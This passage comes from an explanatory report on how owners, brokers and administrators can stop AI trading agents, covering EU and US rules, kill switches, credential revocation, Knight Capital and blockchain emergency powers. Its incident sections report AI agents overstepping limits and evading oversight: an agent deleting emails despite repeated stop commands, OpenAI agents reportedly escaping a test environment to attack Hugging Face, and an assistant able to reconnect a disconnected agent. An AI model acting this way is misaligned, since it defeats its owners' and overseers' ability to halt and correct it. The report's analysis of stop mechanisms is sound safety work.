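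Even where the rule applies, its financial controls exist to limit the broker's exposure and protect the market. A broker could lose money if a customer buys more than they can pay for, but not if an agent spends the customer's own cash on a bad stock. The rule does not require anyone to check whether an order matches what the owner asked for.

### The European rules on algorithmic trading

The European Union regulates algorithmic trading as an activity. MiFID II, its main law on investment firms and trading venues, defines this as trading in which a computer automatically determines parameters of an order, with limited or no human intervention. RTS 6, a set of technical standards under that law, specifies how firms must test and control such trading. The *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (February 2026) explains how the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA)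 interprets the law and the standards.

Under ESMA's broad reading of the definition, trading is algorithmic if software decides whether to place an order, when, at what price, in what quantity, or how to manage it afterwards. A program that only points out an opportunity to a trader doesn't count, as long as the execution is not algorithmic. But if the program chooses the quantity, the trading is algorithmic even if a person then approves the order. A setting like Robinhood's trade approvals would therefore not by itself take an agent's orders outside the definition.

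The duties fall on investment firms and members of trading venues. A retail customer who connects an agent is neither, and doesn't have to test or report it. The broker's duties are less clear. When one market participant's algorithm starts an order and another firm executes it, ESMA treats the executing firm as engaged in algorithmic trading and responsible for complying with RTS 6. If only one of the two is an investment firm, that firm is responsible.

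Read literally, this could cover a broker that executes orders from a customer's Claude. But ESMA's example has one firm generating orders for another, and its guidance on this point doesn't mention retail customers with their own agents. The literal reading would also be hard to apply in full. RTS 6 requires firms to test algorithms before use and after every material change, and a broker can't test an agent whose prompt the customer may rewrite every day. Christiana Aristidou, a lawyer Adoni interviewed, thinks the rules could cover some cases, such as an agent that is allowed to determine the price, quantity or timing of an order, though that description fits almost any trading agent.

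ESMA is clearer about direct electronic access, which lets a firm's client send orders to a trading venue under the firm's code. The firm must apply its own checks to every order, separate from the client's, and only the firm may change its checks. The firm alone is responsible for the compliance of a client that is not itself an investment firm. Retail customers don't usually have this access, but a small company that runs trading agents might.

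A broker not covered by RTS 6 still has general duties under MiFID II. ESMA expects such firms to have controls against erroneous orders, such as limits on price and order value and checks that the customer has enough cash. A European broker that sends a retail agent's orders to an exchange should therefore have some checks whether or not RTS 6 applies. RTS 6 would also require testing, a yearly self-assessment and specific controls.

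Many customers of IG, eToro and ThinkMarkets trade contracts for difference, in which customer and broker settle the change in an asset's price without the customer owning the asset. The broker is usually the other party to the contract, and the customer's order doesn't go to an exchange. ESMA describes the pre-trade controls in RTS 6 as applying to orders sent to a trading venue, so they may not cover these trades, even when the same agent gives the same instruction as it would for an exchange order.

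#### If the broker supplies the agent

When an investment firm itself trades with an algorithm obtained from somebody else, ESMA considers the firm "fully and solely responsible" for compliance. The firm must understand the algorithm well enough to control it and must be able to suspend it without the supplier's consent. A European broker that offered its own agents, built on a model from OpenAI or Anthropic, would probably fall under this rule, although ESMA does not discuss that product.

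Model changes would then be a recurring problem. ESMA's list of changes that may call for new tests includes retraining a machine-learning component and replacing an outside provider. ESMA also warns that small changes can add up to a material one. Roberts reports that Robinhood's customers can choose among three models, two from OpenAI and one from Anthropic. A European broker with a similar menu would have to test each model, and test it again whenever the provider updated it. The broker's compliance staff would also need a general understanding of how the system works. ESMA adds that the algorithms should be explainable, which is hard to achieve with a language model that may answer the same question differently on another day.

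The EU's AI Act adds few requirements for now. ESMA notes that the Act does not class AI used in algorithmic trading as high-risk, though the list of high-risk uses is subject to annual review. Systems that interact directly with people must still meet transparency requirements.

#### Controls that RTS 6 requires

RTS 6 calls for limits on an order's price, value and volume, on the number of messages a firm sends, and on how often a strategy may repeat automatically. A firm may leave out a limit if it isn't relevant or if another control does the same job, but it must justify the omission in its yearly self-assessment.

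These limits must be hard blocks, which a trader can't override. ESMA doesn't accept a limit that the trading desk can lift, or one that a trader can get around by splitting a large order into small ones. It also recommends soft blocks with lower thresholds, which warn the trader and preferably require a deliberate action before the order goes ahead. A Robinhood customer's own settings are closer to a soft block, because the customer can change them at any time.

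A firm also needs a kill switch. A draft of *RTS 6* (2015) described a function for withdrawing all of a firm's orders or selected ones, and the final standards kept the requirement. Robinhood's disconnect button blocks new orders from the agent, while a firm's kill switch also cancels orders waiting on an exchange, though neither can undo a completed trade.

A firm can withdraw selected orders only if it knows where each one came from. The draft said that firms should always know which algorithm, trader or client was responsible for an order. A broker knows which customer's agent sent an order, but it may not know which model the agent uses. If a faulty update made every agent on one model sell at once, a broker without that information could stop them only by cutting off all agents or by working through the accounts one at a time.

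ESMA (2026) describes the briefing as a non-binding tool for national supervisors, but the law firm CMS advises firms to treat it as a clear statement of what supervisors expect (*ESMA Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU*).

### Would these checks have stopped the overnight purchases?

In the overnight example, an agent bought 500 dollars of the same stock every ten minutes until it had spent 10,000. Assume that each rule applies to the broker:

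| Check | Who sets it | Effect on the twenty purchases |
|---|---|---|
| Approval of each trade | Customer | Holds the first order until the owner wakes |
| Credit limit (US) | Broker | None, because the account held enough cash |
| Price and size limits (US and EU) | Broker | None, because each order was small and at the market price |
| Check for duplicates (US) | Broker | Stops them only if it compares orders ten minutes apart |
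| Limit on repeated execution (EU) | Broker | Stops them once they reach the broker's chosen number |

The last two checks could have saved the owner most of the money, but both depend on limits that the broker sets. A broker worried about a program that sends a thousand orders a second might look for duplicates only within a few seconds and allow hundreds of repetitions, which would protect the market but not the owner.

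Stricter settings would also block some orders that customers want, such as the second or third order from a customer who means to buy at every dip. FINRA dealt with a related problem at Robinhood in March 2025. Robinhood had been converting market orders, which accept whatever price is available, into limit orders, which fail if the price moves too far. Some orders failed, and customers who entered them again got worse prices. Robinhood agreed to pay $3.75 million in restitution. FINRA faulted it for describing the practice to customers inaccurately or incompletely, not for limiting the price.

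A soft block would suit the overnight case better. The broker could let three identical orders through, then hold the fourth and message the owner. An owner who wanted the purchases could approve the rest. If the owner was asleep, the agent would have bought 1,500 dollars of the stock instead of 10,000, and at the same rate of loss the owner would have lost about 270 dollars instead of 1,800. None of the rules described here requires a broker to do this for customers trading with their own cash.

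### FINRA's guidance and the limits of human review

FINRA's *GenAI*, part of its guidance to brokers for 2026, states that FINRA's rules apply to AI as they do to any other technology. Each firm must have a supervisory system that suits its business. FINRA warns that agents may act without human approval, go beyond what the user authorised, or reason in so many steps that the outcome is hard to trace. It suggests that firms consider how to monitor what an agent can access, how to record and restrict its actions, and where to have a person review them.

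The guidance is for firms that develop or use agents, so it applies more directly to Robinhood's own agents than to a customer's Claude. FINRA says only that firms "may wish to consider" these measures, and it sets no limit on what an agent may do. One of its more practical suggestions, which covers generative AI in general, is that firms log prompts and outputs and record which model version they used and when. With those records, a broker could find all the accounts that a faulty update had affected.

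US policy on customers' own agents was still developing in the second half of 2026. In June, a group of House Democrats asked the SEC in a letter how it oversees agentic trading, and at the end of September Roberts described the law as still evolving.

The Bank of England has more doubts about human review. Adoni reports that Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor, told a European Central Bank forum in June that people cannot realistically review or approve automated actions at the speed of agentic trading. The alternatives under consideration include circuit breakers, which automatically halt trading in a share or a whole market after a sharp price move, and kill switches.

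Breeden's objection is strongest for agents that react to each other within seconds, because the price would change before a person had read one request. It is weaker for a retail agent that checks a price every ten minutes, since the owner could easily review six requests an hour while awake. But owners sleep, go to work and stop reading requests after approving fifty sensible trades. Approval could still work well for rare decisions, such as a trade that would use more than a quarter of the account.

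Breeden also warned that agents could follow each other and all do the same thing faster than any earlier system. Circuit breakers address this danger by halting trading in a share, which would give people time to find out why thousands of agents were selling it. But a halt would also stop trading by people who had never used an agent, and it would not be triggered by one small account that spent its cash overnight on a stock whose price was hardly moving.

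A broker can aim its kill switch more narrowly, at one customer's agent or, if it records which model each agent uses, at every agent on a certain model. It would still have to choose between acting on early signs of a malfunction and waiting for proof. If it cut off every agent on a model because a few had malfunctioned, it would also stop sound agents that were about to sell a falling share.

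## What happens when an agent is stopped

Suppose the owner in the overnight example wakes at five past two instead of eight. The agent has made seven purchases and spent 3,500 of the 10,000 dollars. Stopping it now would keep the other 6,500 dollars in cash, and at the same rate of loss, the owner would lose about 630 dollars instead of 1,800. The owner could tell the agent to stop, shut down the computer it runs on, disconnect it from the broker, or ask the broker to block the account. These steps act on different systems, and none undoes the seven purchases.

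### Where a stop takes effect

*Agent-to-Agent Finance* (Gong, 2026) describes how a financial intention becomes binding in stages, from quote to order, trade, cleared obligation and finally settlement. The owner's rights and debts change only when the agent sends a payment instruction or signs a transaction, so a wrong prediction inside the agent loses no money by itself. A stop therefore affects only instructions and transactions that have not yet passed the point where someone applies it.

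| Layer | Who can act | How fast | What survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model process (the running software) | Whoever runs the machine | Seconds, for someone who can reach it | Credentials, tasks scheduled elsewhere, submitted orders, positions |
| Credential | Owner, or the company that issued it | At the agent's next request, or when the blockchain records the change | Other credentials, submitted orders, positions |
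| Order gateway | Broker or other platform administrator | At once if automatic; otherwise as fast as a person decides | Orders already at an exchange, positions |
| Vault contract | Owner; administrator, if the code allows it | Usually seconds after somebody sends the transaction | Completed trades, positions, debts |
| Settlement | Normally nobody | Too late for a stop | Everything the agent has done |

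Ending the model process is simple if the agent runs on the owner's laptop, but the agent may have started work on other machines. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes an agent that puts a message in another company's queue and makes a reservation there. Its controller then cancels the task, revokes the agent's credential and sees the process end. But the other company already has the message and can still complete the reservation.

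Scheduled trades create the same problem. If trade approvals were off, a task scheduled by one of Robinhood's employee testers could keep trading after the tester closed the app, until the tester paused or deleted the task.

Cancelling a task doesn't guarantee that the work ends, either. Zhu and Wang write that under MCP, the standard through which outside agents connect to Robinhood, cancelling a long-running task is only a request, and the receiving system may already be too far along to stop. In *Stop Means Stop*, Khan (2026) measured how well stop controls work in agent frameworks, the toolkits used to build agents. Zhu and Wang's summary of the failures includes work that continued after it was cancelled, tasks that kept running after a timeout, and actions that ran again.

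Revoking the credential works wherever the agent's software is running. Cobo's *Freeze and revoke* describes a temporary and a permanent version. A freeze suspends the agent's access to a wallet, which the owner can restore instantly. A revocation permanently ends one of the agent's pacts with its owner and invalidates that pact's key. In both cases, Cobo rejects the agent's next request. The agent can propose a new pact after a revocation, so an owner who approves requests without reading them could give it access again.

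An agent may have given parts of its task to other agents, each with its own credential. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes a contractual kill switch that would invalidate every credential derived from the revoked one. Even then, a copy of the credential could still work with any counterparty that had not yet received the revocation. Revocation can also leave pending requests in place. Superform, whose vaults invest deposits to earn a yield, warns that revoking a manager's permission does not automatically cancel an emergency withdrawal the manager has just requested.

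The order gateway accepts or rejects orders before they reach the market. Blocking an agent there works even if nobody knows where it is running or what has gone wrong with it. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) describes an example from outside finance. In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without knowing its source, and OpenAI took another four days to trace the attack to its own agents.

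Zhu and Wang's tests also support placing a block at the receiving end. They scheduled an action, stopped the agent in different ways, and checked whether the action still took effect. It did in two runs that only cancelled the agent's work and in one that only withdrew its authority centrally, but not in the runs where the receiving system also had a block. The tests involved no real outside companies, so they don't measure how often such late actions happen. They do suggest that an owner should check with the broker or vault, rather than the agent's software, whether a stop has worked. If any part of the evidence is missing, Zhu and Wang's method reports "indeterminate" rather than success.

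On a blockchain, the vault contract can act as the gateway. A pause takes effect only once the blockchain has recorded it, and the agent's transaction may be recorded first. The person sending the pause usually needs some of the blockchain's currency, such as ETH, to pay the transaction fee, so an owner who has put all their ETH into the vault may be unable to stop the agent.

### Why the switch has to be outside the model

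Typing "stop" into the chat may be an owner's quickest option, but it is also the least reliable, because the message goes to the model that is making the mistake.

In February 2026 Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, connected an agent called OpenClaw to an email inbox and told it to confirm before acting. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026), Yue reported that the agent lost this instruction during context compaction, in which software shortens a long working record to fit the model's input limit. The agent began deleting emails and continued despite repeated commands to stop. "I couldn't stop it from my phone," Yue wrote in a post that PC Gamer reproduced. Yue had to run to the Mac mini that hosted the agent and end the process.

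This is one person's account, and it concerns emails rather than money, but an owner who controls a trading agent by chat depends on the same mechanism. In the overnight example, the model has already misread one instruction seven times, and it could misread a message saying "stop buying" too. The incident also shows that a switch outside the model has to be within the owner's reach, so an owner who is travelling needs one that works from a phone.

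*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* advises developers to build shutdown mechanisms that operate outside the agent's reasoning and that the agent cannot tamper with. It also recommends intermediate steps, such as slowing or isolating an agent, before shutting it down. Tampering is harder to prevent when one assistant handles much of a person's life. If the owner has given the assistant the password to the brokerage account, the assistant may be able to reconnect a trading agent that the owner has just disconnected.

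The law does little to guarantee that owners can stop their agents. Perez notes that the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to have a "stop" button or similar procedure that brings them to a halt in a safe state. But *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) finds that agents are not necessarily high-risk systems under the Act, and the duties for agents that are high-risk will not apply until December 2027 or August 2028. The wording also leaves unclear what a safe state is for an investment account, since an agent halted while holding a falling stock makes no new trades but continues to lose money.

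Perez also had two language models classify about 1,400 incidents of AI harm. In roughly 80% of the 1,213 incidents that remained after screening, nobody stopped the system. Where a stop had been possible, the missing element was mostly the technical means in incidents involving agents and legal or institutional authority in those involving economic harm. A losing trading agent falls into both groups, so the figures don't show which problem its owner is more likely to have.

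### Pause, revocation, liquidation and withdrawal

Once the agent can no longer trade, somebody has to decide what to do with its holdings. The best choice depends largely on whether the agent has borrowed.

A **pause** gives the owner time to think, but it is risky for an account with borrowed money. Suppose an agent buys shares with 10,000 dollars of its owner's money and 10,000 borrowed dollars, and the broker requires the owner's stake to stay above 25% of the shares' value. If the shares fall by more than a third, the owner's stake falls below 25% and the broker can sell them. A paused agent can't sell some of the shares before that happens, as a working agent might have.

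Some pauses stop the owner as well as the agent. Pacifica's *Risk Controls* describes a trading halt on an exchange that offers leveraged trading. The halt rejects every order on a vault, whether a person or an agent submits it. Pacifica's liquidation software sets the halt automatically, and the vault's manager must add money to lift it. A manager without spare money can't even place an order to reduce the position. Superform's vault pause can also block investors from redeeming their money, and it does not pay off any debt.

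Revoking an agent's access takes away its ability to fix its own mistakes. Robinhood gives outside agents a tool for cancelling open orders, but a disconnected agent can no longer use it. If the agent has left an order to buy at a lower price, that order can still go through after the agent is disconnected, unless the owner cancels the order separately. Robinhood (2026) described disconnecting as a way to "pause trading", which may lead some customers to think that it also suspends waiting orders.

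**Liquidation** ends the exposure but turns a paper loss into a real one and adds fees. It is the worst response to a false alarm. When a token on DX Terminal Pro crashed during its elimination, its holders were due compensation, so an owner who used emergency liquidation then would have sold when holding could have paid more. With borrowed money, however, liquidating early may leave the owner with more than a forced liquidation at a lower price.

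**Withdrawal** protects only money that the agent has not spent. In the overnight example, the owner could move 6,500 dollars out of the agent's account, leaving the agent nothing to buy with. But in an account with borrowed money, spare cash helps secure the loan, so withdrawing it makes a forced sale more likely. Withdrawals from a shared vault can also be unfair, because those who leave first may take the cash and leave the others with holdings that are harder to sell.

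The order of these steps matters because pausing a Superform vault may block the emergency exit, a separate function that pulls money out of one investment. The exit also has a default slippage limit of 0.5%, so in a fast-falling market it may fail for lack of an acceptable price. Superform advises administrators to "use the narrowest control that solves the problem". Morpho's *Emergency Procedures (Vaults V2)* takes a similar approach. If one lending market becomes too risky, the default response is to restrict and leave that market while keeping the vault connected to the others.

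For an owner with no borrowed money, the safest sequence is usually to block new purchases, cancel waiting orders, and only then decide whether to sell. An agent that has borrowed needs a stop that still accepts orders to reduce its positions, which a general pause would block.

### How much an agent can commit before the stop works

The damage before a stop depends on how much each trade may use, how often the agent trades, and how long the stop takes. Let *f* be the share of the remaining cash that the agent may spend on one trade, *n* the number of trades an hour, and *T* the hours until the stop takes effect. After one trade, a share 1 − *f* of the cash is left. After two trades, (1 − *f*)² is left, and after *nT* trades, (1 − *f*)^(*nT*). The share that the agent has committed is therefore:

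1 − (1 − *f*)^(*nT*)

Suppose an agent commits its limit of 5% of the remaining cash on each trade, trades 12 times an hour and takes two hours to stop. It makes 24 trades in that time, which leaves 0.95^24, or about 29%, of the cash uncommitted. On an account of 10,000 dollars, it has committed about 7,080 dollars, or 71%.

DX Terminal Pro charges a fee of 2.3% per swap, which leaves the agent with tokens worth 6,917 dollars after its purchases. If the tokens then fell by 20%, they would be worth 5,534 dollars, and the fee for selling would leave 5,407. The owner would have lost about 1,670 dollars, or 17% of the account, despite a limit that seemed cautious. A 20% fall is not extreme for memecoins, since Barton and colleagues describe daily moves of 10% to 50% as typical for the tokens in the event.

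The same assumptions give these results for other delays:

| Time until the stop works | Trades | Share committed | Loss on 10,000 dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 2 | 10% | 230 dollars |
| 30 minutes | 6 | 26% | 630 dollars |
| 2 hours | 24 | 71% | 1,670 dollars |
| 8 hours | 96 | 99% | 2,350 dollars |

These worst cases assume that the agent buys at every opportunity. DX Terminal Pro's agents took about 300,000 on-chain actions in 7.5 million turns, or about one every 25 turns. At that rate, an agent with 12 turns an hour would make about one trade in two hours and commit 5% of its cash. Even on the highest activity setting, it would make about four trades in that time and commit 19%, or less if some of the trades were sales. The formula also ignores the effect of the agent's own purchases on the price. The formula is most useful for a malfunctioning agent, because misreading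 an instruction can make an agent that rarely trades do so at every turn.

If each trade uses a fixed sum, as in the overnight example, the agent commits that sum times *nT*, until the cash runs out. In either case, a limit on total purchases caps the damage however long the stop takes. Without one, the owner depends on *T* being short. *T* includes the time to detect the problem, decide to act, transmit the stop, and wait for it to settle, meaning that the system has recorded and applied it.

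Suppose the two hours consist of 100 minutes before the owner notices, 15 minutes of deciding, four minutes to reach a wallet and send the transaction, and one minute for the blockchain to record it. A kill switch that eliminated the four minutes would reduce the committed share only from 71% to 70%, while an alert that halved the detection time would reduce it to 51%. An owner who is asleep or at work would therefore benefit much more from a loud alarm after the third identical purchase than from the one-tap disconnection that platforms advertise.

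Automatic stops can cut the time needed to detect a problem and decide to act to almost nothing, but they create false alarms. A rule that pauses an agent after a 5% loss would trigger constantly if the agent trades tokens whose prices move 10% to 50% a day. A rule that counts unusual repetitions may work better, because it responds to odd behavior by the agent rather than to a fall in the market.

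### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

On 1 August 2012, staff at Knight Capital, a large American broker, noticed a problem soon after the market opened, but the firm took about 45 minutes to stop the faulty system. It lost more than 460 million dollars. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes the events in detail. Knight settled without admitting or denying this account.

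The fault was in SMARS, a program that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. SMARS still contained an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. In 2005 Knight moved the code that signalled to Power Peg that an order was complete, and did not test whether the function would still stop correctly. In July 2012 Knight installed new SMARS code for a New York Stock Exchange programme. The new code reused a setting that had once switched on Power Peg. A technician missed one of the eight servers during the installation, and nobody checked the work.

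When the programme began on 1 August, seven servers handled their orders correctly, but the eighth started Power Peg, which kept sending orders without counting the shares it had already traded. From 212 customer orders, SMARS generated millions of orders and more than four million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy and $3.15 billion of short positions (shares it had sold without owning).

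#### The warnings

Knight's systems began emailing a group of staff about the error at about 8:01 that morning, long before the market opened at 9:30 and the first bad trade was made. The 97 emails identified the error as "Power Peg disabled", but Knight had not designed them as alerts, and staff generally did not read them.

After the market opened, senior staff saw a large position growing in an account with a $2 million limit. But Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could block orders. The monitoring program recorded trades only after they happened, did not display the limits, and fell behind when volumes were high. A person watching it had to remember the limit, notice the breach and persuade somebody to act.

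#### The failed repair

Knight had no procedure for such an incident. Its technology team looked for the cause while SMARS kept trading, and removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working. That made matters worse, because new orders then activated Power Peg on those servers too.

The SEC concluded that Knight's technology staff had needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system from the market. Knight had not put an automatic stop on SMARS, though one of its trading groups already had some strategies that shut down when they exceeded their loss limits.

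Disconnecting SMARS would have interrupted sound orders from many customers, because the program normally handled about 1% or more of all trading in American shares and most of its servers were working. That may help to explain why technicians tried to repair it first. But Knight lost an average of about 10 million dollars for each minute SMARS kept running, and it still held billions of dollars in unwanted positions after the program was stopped. In October 2013 Knight agreed to pay 12 million dollars in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule.

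The repair of SMARS went wrong even though the system had no language model and its engineers could read every line of the code. A developer who tries to fix a live agent by rewriting its prompt is less able to predict the result, because nobody can be sure how the model will interpret the new text. It is safer to cut off the agent's ability to trade first and test the new prompt afterwards.

### Stopping many agents at once

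Knight had to deal with one faulty program. A platform administrator may have to stop thousands of agents that hold the same assets, and stopping them can itself move the market.

Agents on DX Terminal Pro often bought the same token at about the same time. On the third day, 1,544 of the 3,454 active vaults bought a token called FEET within one hour. If DXRG had liquidated every vault at the end of that hour, it would have had to sell FEET for up to 45% of them at once.

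The agents also sold together. Barton and colleagues counted 3,878 sell cascades in the three weeks, defining a cascade as at least ten vaults selling the same token within ten minutes. The largest, in a token called POOPCOIN, consisted of 438 sales with a median gap of 9.5 seconds. Barton and colleagues did not isolate a cause. The agents could not communicate, but they used the same model and similar prompts and saw the same market data, so one agent's sale could help prompt the next.

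These were ordinary sales that agents chose to make, not shutdowns, so they are only an analogy for a mass liquidation. They show that hundreds of vaults can sell one token in quick succession, but not what a forced sale would do to its price. A forced sale could be faster because the software would not have to wait for each agent's next turn.

A simple trading pool's pricing rule gives a rough idea of the cost. In the basic design that Uniswap made popular, a pool holds two currencies, and the product of the two balances stays constant, apart from fees. For example, in a pool with 100 ETH and a million tokens, each token is worth 0.0001 ETH. If 100 vaults hold 5,000 tokens each, each vault's tokens are worth 0.5 ETH at that price. A vault that sells alone receives almost the full 0.5 ETH. If all 100 sell, the first still receives almost 0.5 ETH, but the last receives only 0.22 ETH. Together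 they receive 33 ETH for tokens with a displayed value of 50 ETH, and the token's price falls by 56%.

Selling in batches would help only if buyers arrived between the batches. On DX Terminal Pro, 92.9% of trades took place in five-minute periods when some agents were buying a token and others were selling it. Only agents could trade during the event, so pausing all of them would also have removed every buyer. An administrator who then liquidated vaults in batches would have sold each batch into a pool with no one buying in between.

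An administrator would usually do less harm by blocking the faulty agents' purchases, leaving sound agents running, and letting owners decide when to sell. But if all the agents use the same model and prompt, a fault in either may affect them all, leaving no sound agents to keep running.

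## Emergency powers of on-chain administrators and payment networks

An administrator can usually stop hundreds of agents on a blockchain at once only if the code already includes that power or the people who run the blockchain agree to change its rules.

Elem and Talmon (2026), in *Legitimate Overrides in Decentralized Protocols*, classify emergency powers by how much they affect and who can use them. A power may cover one account, one feature, a whole protocol (a set of smart contracts that together provide a service such as lending), one asset or an entire blockchain. It may belong to a fixed group of keyholders, an appointed committee or everyone with a vote.

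Elem and Talmon estimate that between 2016 and 2026, thefts and exploits caused about $10 billion in losses that emergency powers might have limited. In the 705 incidents they studied, actions aimed at one account or feature contained the damage at least as often as broader ones, and their typical response time was slightly shorter. But people probably choose narrow measures when the problem is easy to isolate, so the comparison doesn't prove that such measures would have worked in the other cases.

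### Guardians, committees and delays

One common design is a guardian that can pause a protocol but not restart it. Alchemix's *Contract roles* describes one such guardian, which can stop new deposits and new loans on a lending protocol. Somebody who stole the guardian's key could cause a nuisance but couldn't take any money, so a single person, or a monitoring program that works at night, can hold the key.

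Powers that can move money need more protection. One safeguard is a multi-signature wallet, which acts only when a set number of keyholders sign. Arbitrum, a network built on top of Ethereum, has a Security Council of twelve, and a member of its forum notes that nine must sign. A thief would therefore have to steal nine keys, but four unavailable or unwilling members can block an urgent action.

Delays protect owners against changes that increase risk. Morpho's *Roles & Capabilities* describes a vault in which a curator sets the limits on each investment. The curator can lower a limit immediately but must wait to raise one. During the wait, a Sentinel can cancel the increase and depositors can leave. The Sentinel can also lower limits and return money to the vault's idle balance, but it cannot add risk.

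This works well for lending vaults because moving money back to cash usually makes them safer. It is harder to apply to a trading agent because closing one position can increase the owner's risk. Suppose an agent owns $10,000 of ETH and has bet the same amount that ETH will fall, so the two positions cancel out. If a guardian closes only the bet, the owner will lose money if ETH falls.

A delay on restarting also prolongs mistaken pauses. Lido's *DeFi Wrapper roles and permissions* describes pooled vaults that an Emergency Committee can pause quickly but that can restart only through a slower, time-delayed process. Even if the committee discovers five minutes after pausing a vault that nothing was wrong, the vault stays paused until the delay has passed.

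An emergency power can also expire. The code may lift a pause after a few days unless somebody renews it, or permanently disable the pause function after a certain date. Elem and Talmon compare emergency powers in code to states of emergency, which governments often extend. Israel has repeatedly renewed the one it declared in 1948, partly because other laws depend on it. Morpho lets a curator irreversibly give up a chosen power through a function called "abdicate", after which nobody can use that power against the owners or to rescue them.

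### Whether owners can leave during a pause

Owners can still withdraw their funds during a pause that blocks only new trades, but a pause that also blocks withdrawals can trap the funds of an owner who has lost confidence in the agent or the administrator.

In the first version of Morpho's vaults, the curator "can't pause the withdrawal of assets", but a withdrawal can still fail if the vault has lent everything out. In the second version, anyone can pay a penalty to force the vault to pull money out of an investment to fund redemptions. But the curator of a second-version vault can also, after a delay, install compliance "gates" that restrict who may send or receive the vault's assets. A gate could presumably block a withdrawal, so an owner should check how long the delay is and whether the curator has abdicated this power.

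Superform's pause, by contrast, blocks redemptions. According to Superform's guide to roles, a "primary manager" runs the vault and can pause and unpause it, but cannot send depositors' assets to an arbitrary wallet, so depositors risk delay rather than theft. If the primary manager pauses the vault and then disappears, depositors must wait for Superform's governance to appoint a replacement, or for a secondary manager to start a recovery process that has its own delay.

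The pause also stops the vault's automated strategies, so an agent could not sell on the depositors' behalf. If the vault's holdings fell by 10% a day during a three-day pause, a $10,000 deposit would shrink to $7,290 before its owner could request a withdrawal.

| Design | Who can pause | What the pause blocks | Who can restart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alchemix | Guardian | New deposits and new loans | Not the guardian |
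| Lido's DeFi Wrapper | Emergency Committee | Deposits, minting, new withdrawal requests or their completion | Governance, after a delay |
| Superform | Primary manager | Redemptions and automated strategies | Primary manager |
| Morpho, first version | Nobody, for withdrawals | Does not apply | Does not apply |

Administrators can have good reasons to block withdrawals for a few hours. If a bug has inflated the value of each depositor's share, those who withdraw first take money that belongs to the others. A thief may also be using the withdrawal function. These reasons are much weaker when an agent has only made bad trades, because the vault's accounts are correct and the owner is asking only for what is left.

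### MakerDAO's shutdown switch

The best-known uses of emergency power on blockchains were responses to theft, market manipulation and the fear of a hostile takeover. None involved AI agents, but like someone who has to halt a faulty agent, the people in charge had to decide quickly, with incomplete information, about other people's money.

MakerDAO, now called Sky, issues DAI, a token meant to be worth one dollar, against collateral that borrowers deposit. Holders of its MKR token voted on how to run the system. Sky's *Emergency Shutdown* describes a mechanism that let a minority of them close the whole system without winning a vote. Once they had deposited a set amount of MKR in a special contract, anyone could start the shutdown. MakerDAO intended this as a defence against a malicious majority of voters or a thief exploiting a critical bug.

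Anyone who deposited MKR to trigger the switch lost it permanently, even if the total never reached the threshold. The remaining holders could vote to compensate depositors but didn't have to. The majority could also notice a small deposit and disarm the switch before others joined in. Sky points out that even an honest majority might do so, to keep troublemakers from shutting down the system.

MakerDAO's *Raise the ESM Minimum Threshold, MKR Vesting* (2022) proposed raising the threshold for triggering an emergency shutdown from 100,000 to 150,000 MKR. A few weeks later, members debated whether to keep the shutdown mechanism at all. *Forum at a Glance* (nothsa, alec and artem_gordon, 2022) summarises the worry that an attacker could bet against MKR and then trigger a shutdown to lower its price. One member calculated that this attack would lose money at the new threshold. The same member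 also raised more basic doubts, saying that nobody had agreed on what would justify a shutdown and that in a crisis holders would be more likely to sell their MKR than to destroy it.

The threshold later rose to 500,000 MKR. MakerDAO's deposit-tracking page, *Emergency Shutdown Module*, listed three deposits totaling 0.001306 MKR, which look like tests. When USDC ran into trouble in March 2023, MakerDAO's voters paused the one module that exchanged USDC for DAI, according to Elem and Talmon. The power to shut down the whole system may be of little use if most emergencies call for a narrower response.

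On 15 May 2025, Sky (2025) asked voters to disable the switch by setting its threshold to infinity, and Sky's documentation now lists the switch as deprecated. ChainSecurity's *Sky ChiefMigration Audit* covered the code for this change but not its economic effects. In the same proposal, Sky introduced Protego, a contract that lets voters cancel an approved change before it takes effect. ChainSecurity also describes emergency measures that Sky wrote in advance and that skip the usual delay.

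These tools are less disruptive and more precise than the old switch, but whoever holds a majority of the votes controls them, even if that is a hostile group.

The usual process would also be far too slow to stop a trading agent. Sky's proposal had a 48-hour delay, after which it could take effect only on weekdays between 14:00 and 21:00 UTC. If voters had approved it at 20:00 on a Friday, it could not have taken effect until 14:00 on Monday, 66 hours later. In that time, an agent that acts 12 times an hour would have taken almost 800 actions.

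### Sui validators and the Cetus theft

On 22 May 2025, a thief took about $223 million from Cetus, the largest exchange on the Sui blockchain. The Block's *Sui DEX Cetus says overlooked flaw in open-source library* explains that a faulty check let the thief deposit a tiny amount of tokens, receive credit for an enormous amount, and withdraw real assets.

ITC.ua's *Cetus Protocol attack* reports that the theft began at 10:30 UTC and that monitoring systems detected a problem at 10:40. Cetus found the source at 10:53 and shut its main pools at 10:57. This was quick by most standards, but the thief needed less than half an hour to take the money.

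Sui's validators, whose computers approve its transactions, then blocked the thief's addresses. Each validator has a configuration file listing addresses whose transactions it will ignore. A transaction needs approval from validators holding more than two-thirds of the stake, which is the Sui currency that validators and their supporters have pledged. Validators holding just over a third can therefore freeze an address by ignoring its transactions. The effort began two hours and twenty minutes after the theft started, according to ITC.ua, or an hour and twenty minutes after, according to The Block. The validators froze about $162 million, but the thief had already moved roughly $60 million to Ethereum, where Sui's validators could not freeze it.

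Blockworks' *$160M in stolen funds puts Sui's decentralization to the test* reports that the freeze needed no formal vote. The Sui Foundation, which supports the network, said it could not block addresses or control validators. But Chainflow (2025), a validator that joined the freeze, wrote that many validators hold a lot of stake from the Foundation, which can create conflicts of interest. Chainflow counted 19 entities that together control more than a third of the stake.

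#### From freezing the money to moving it

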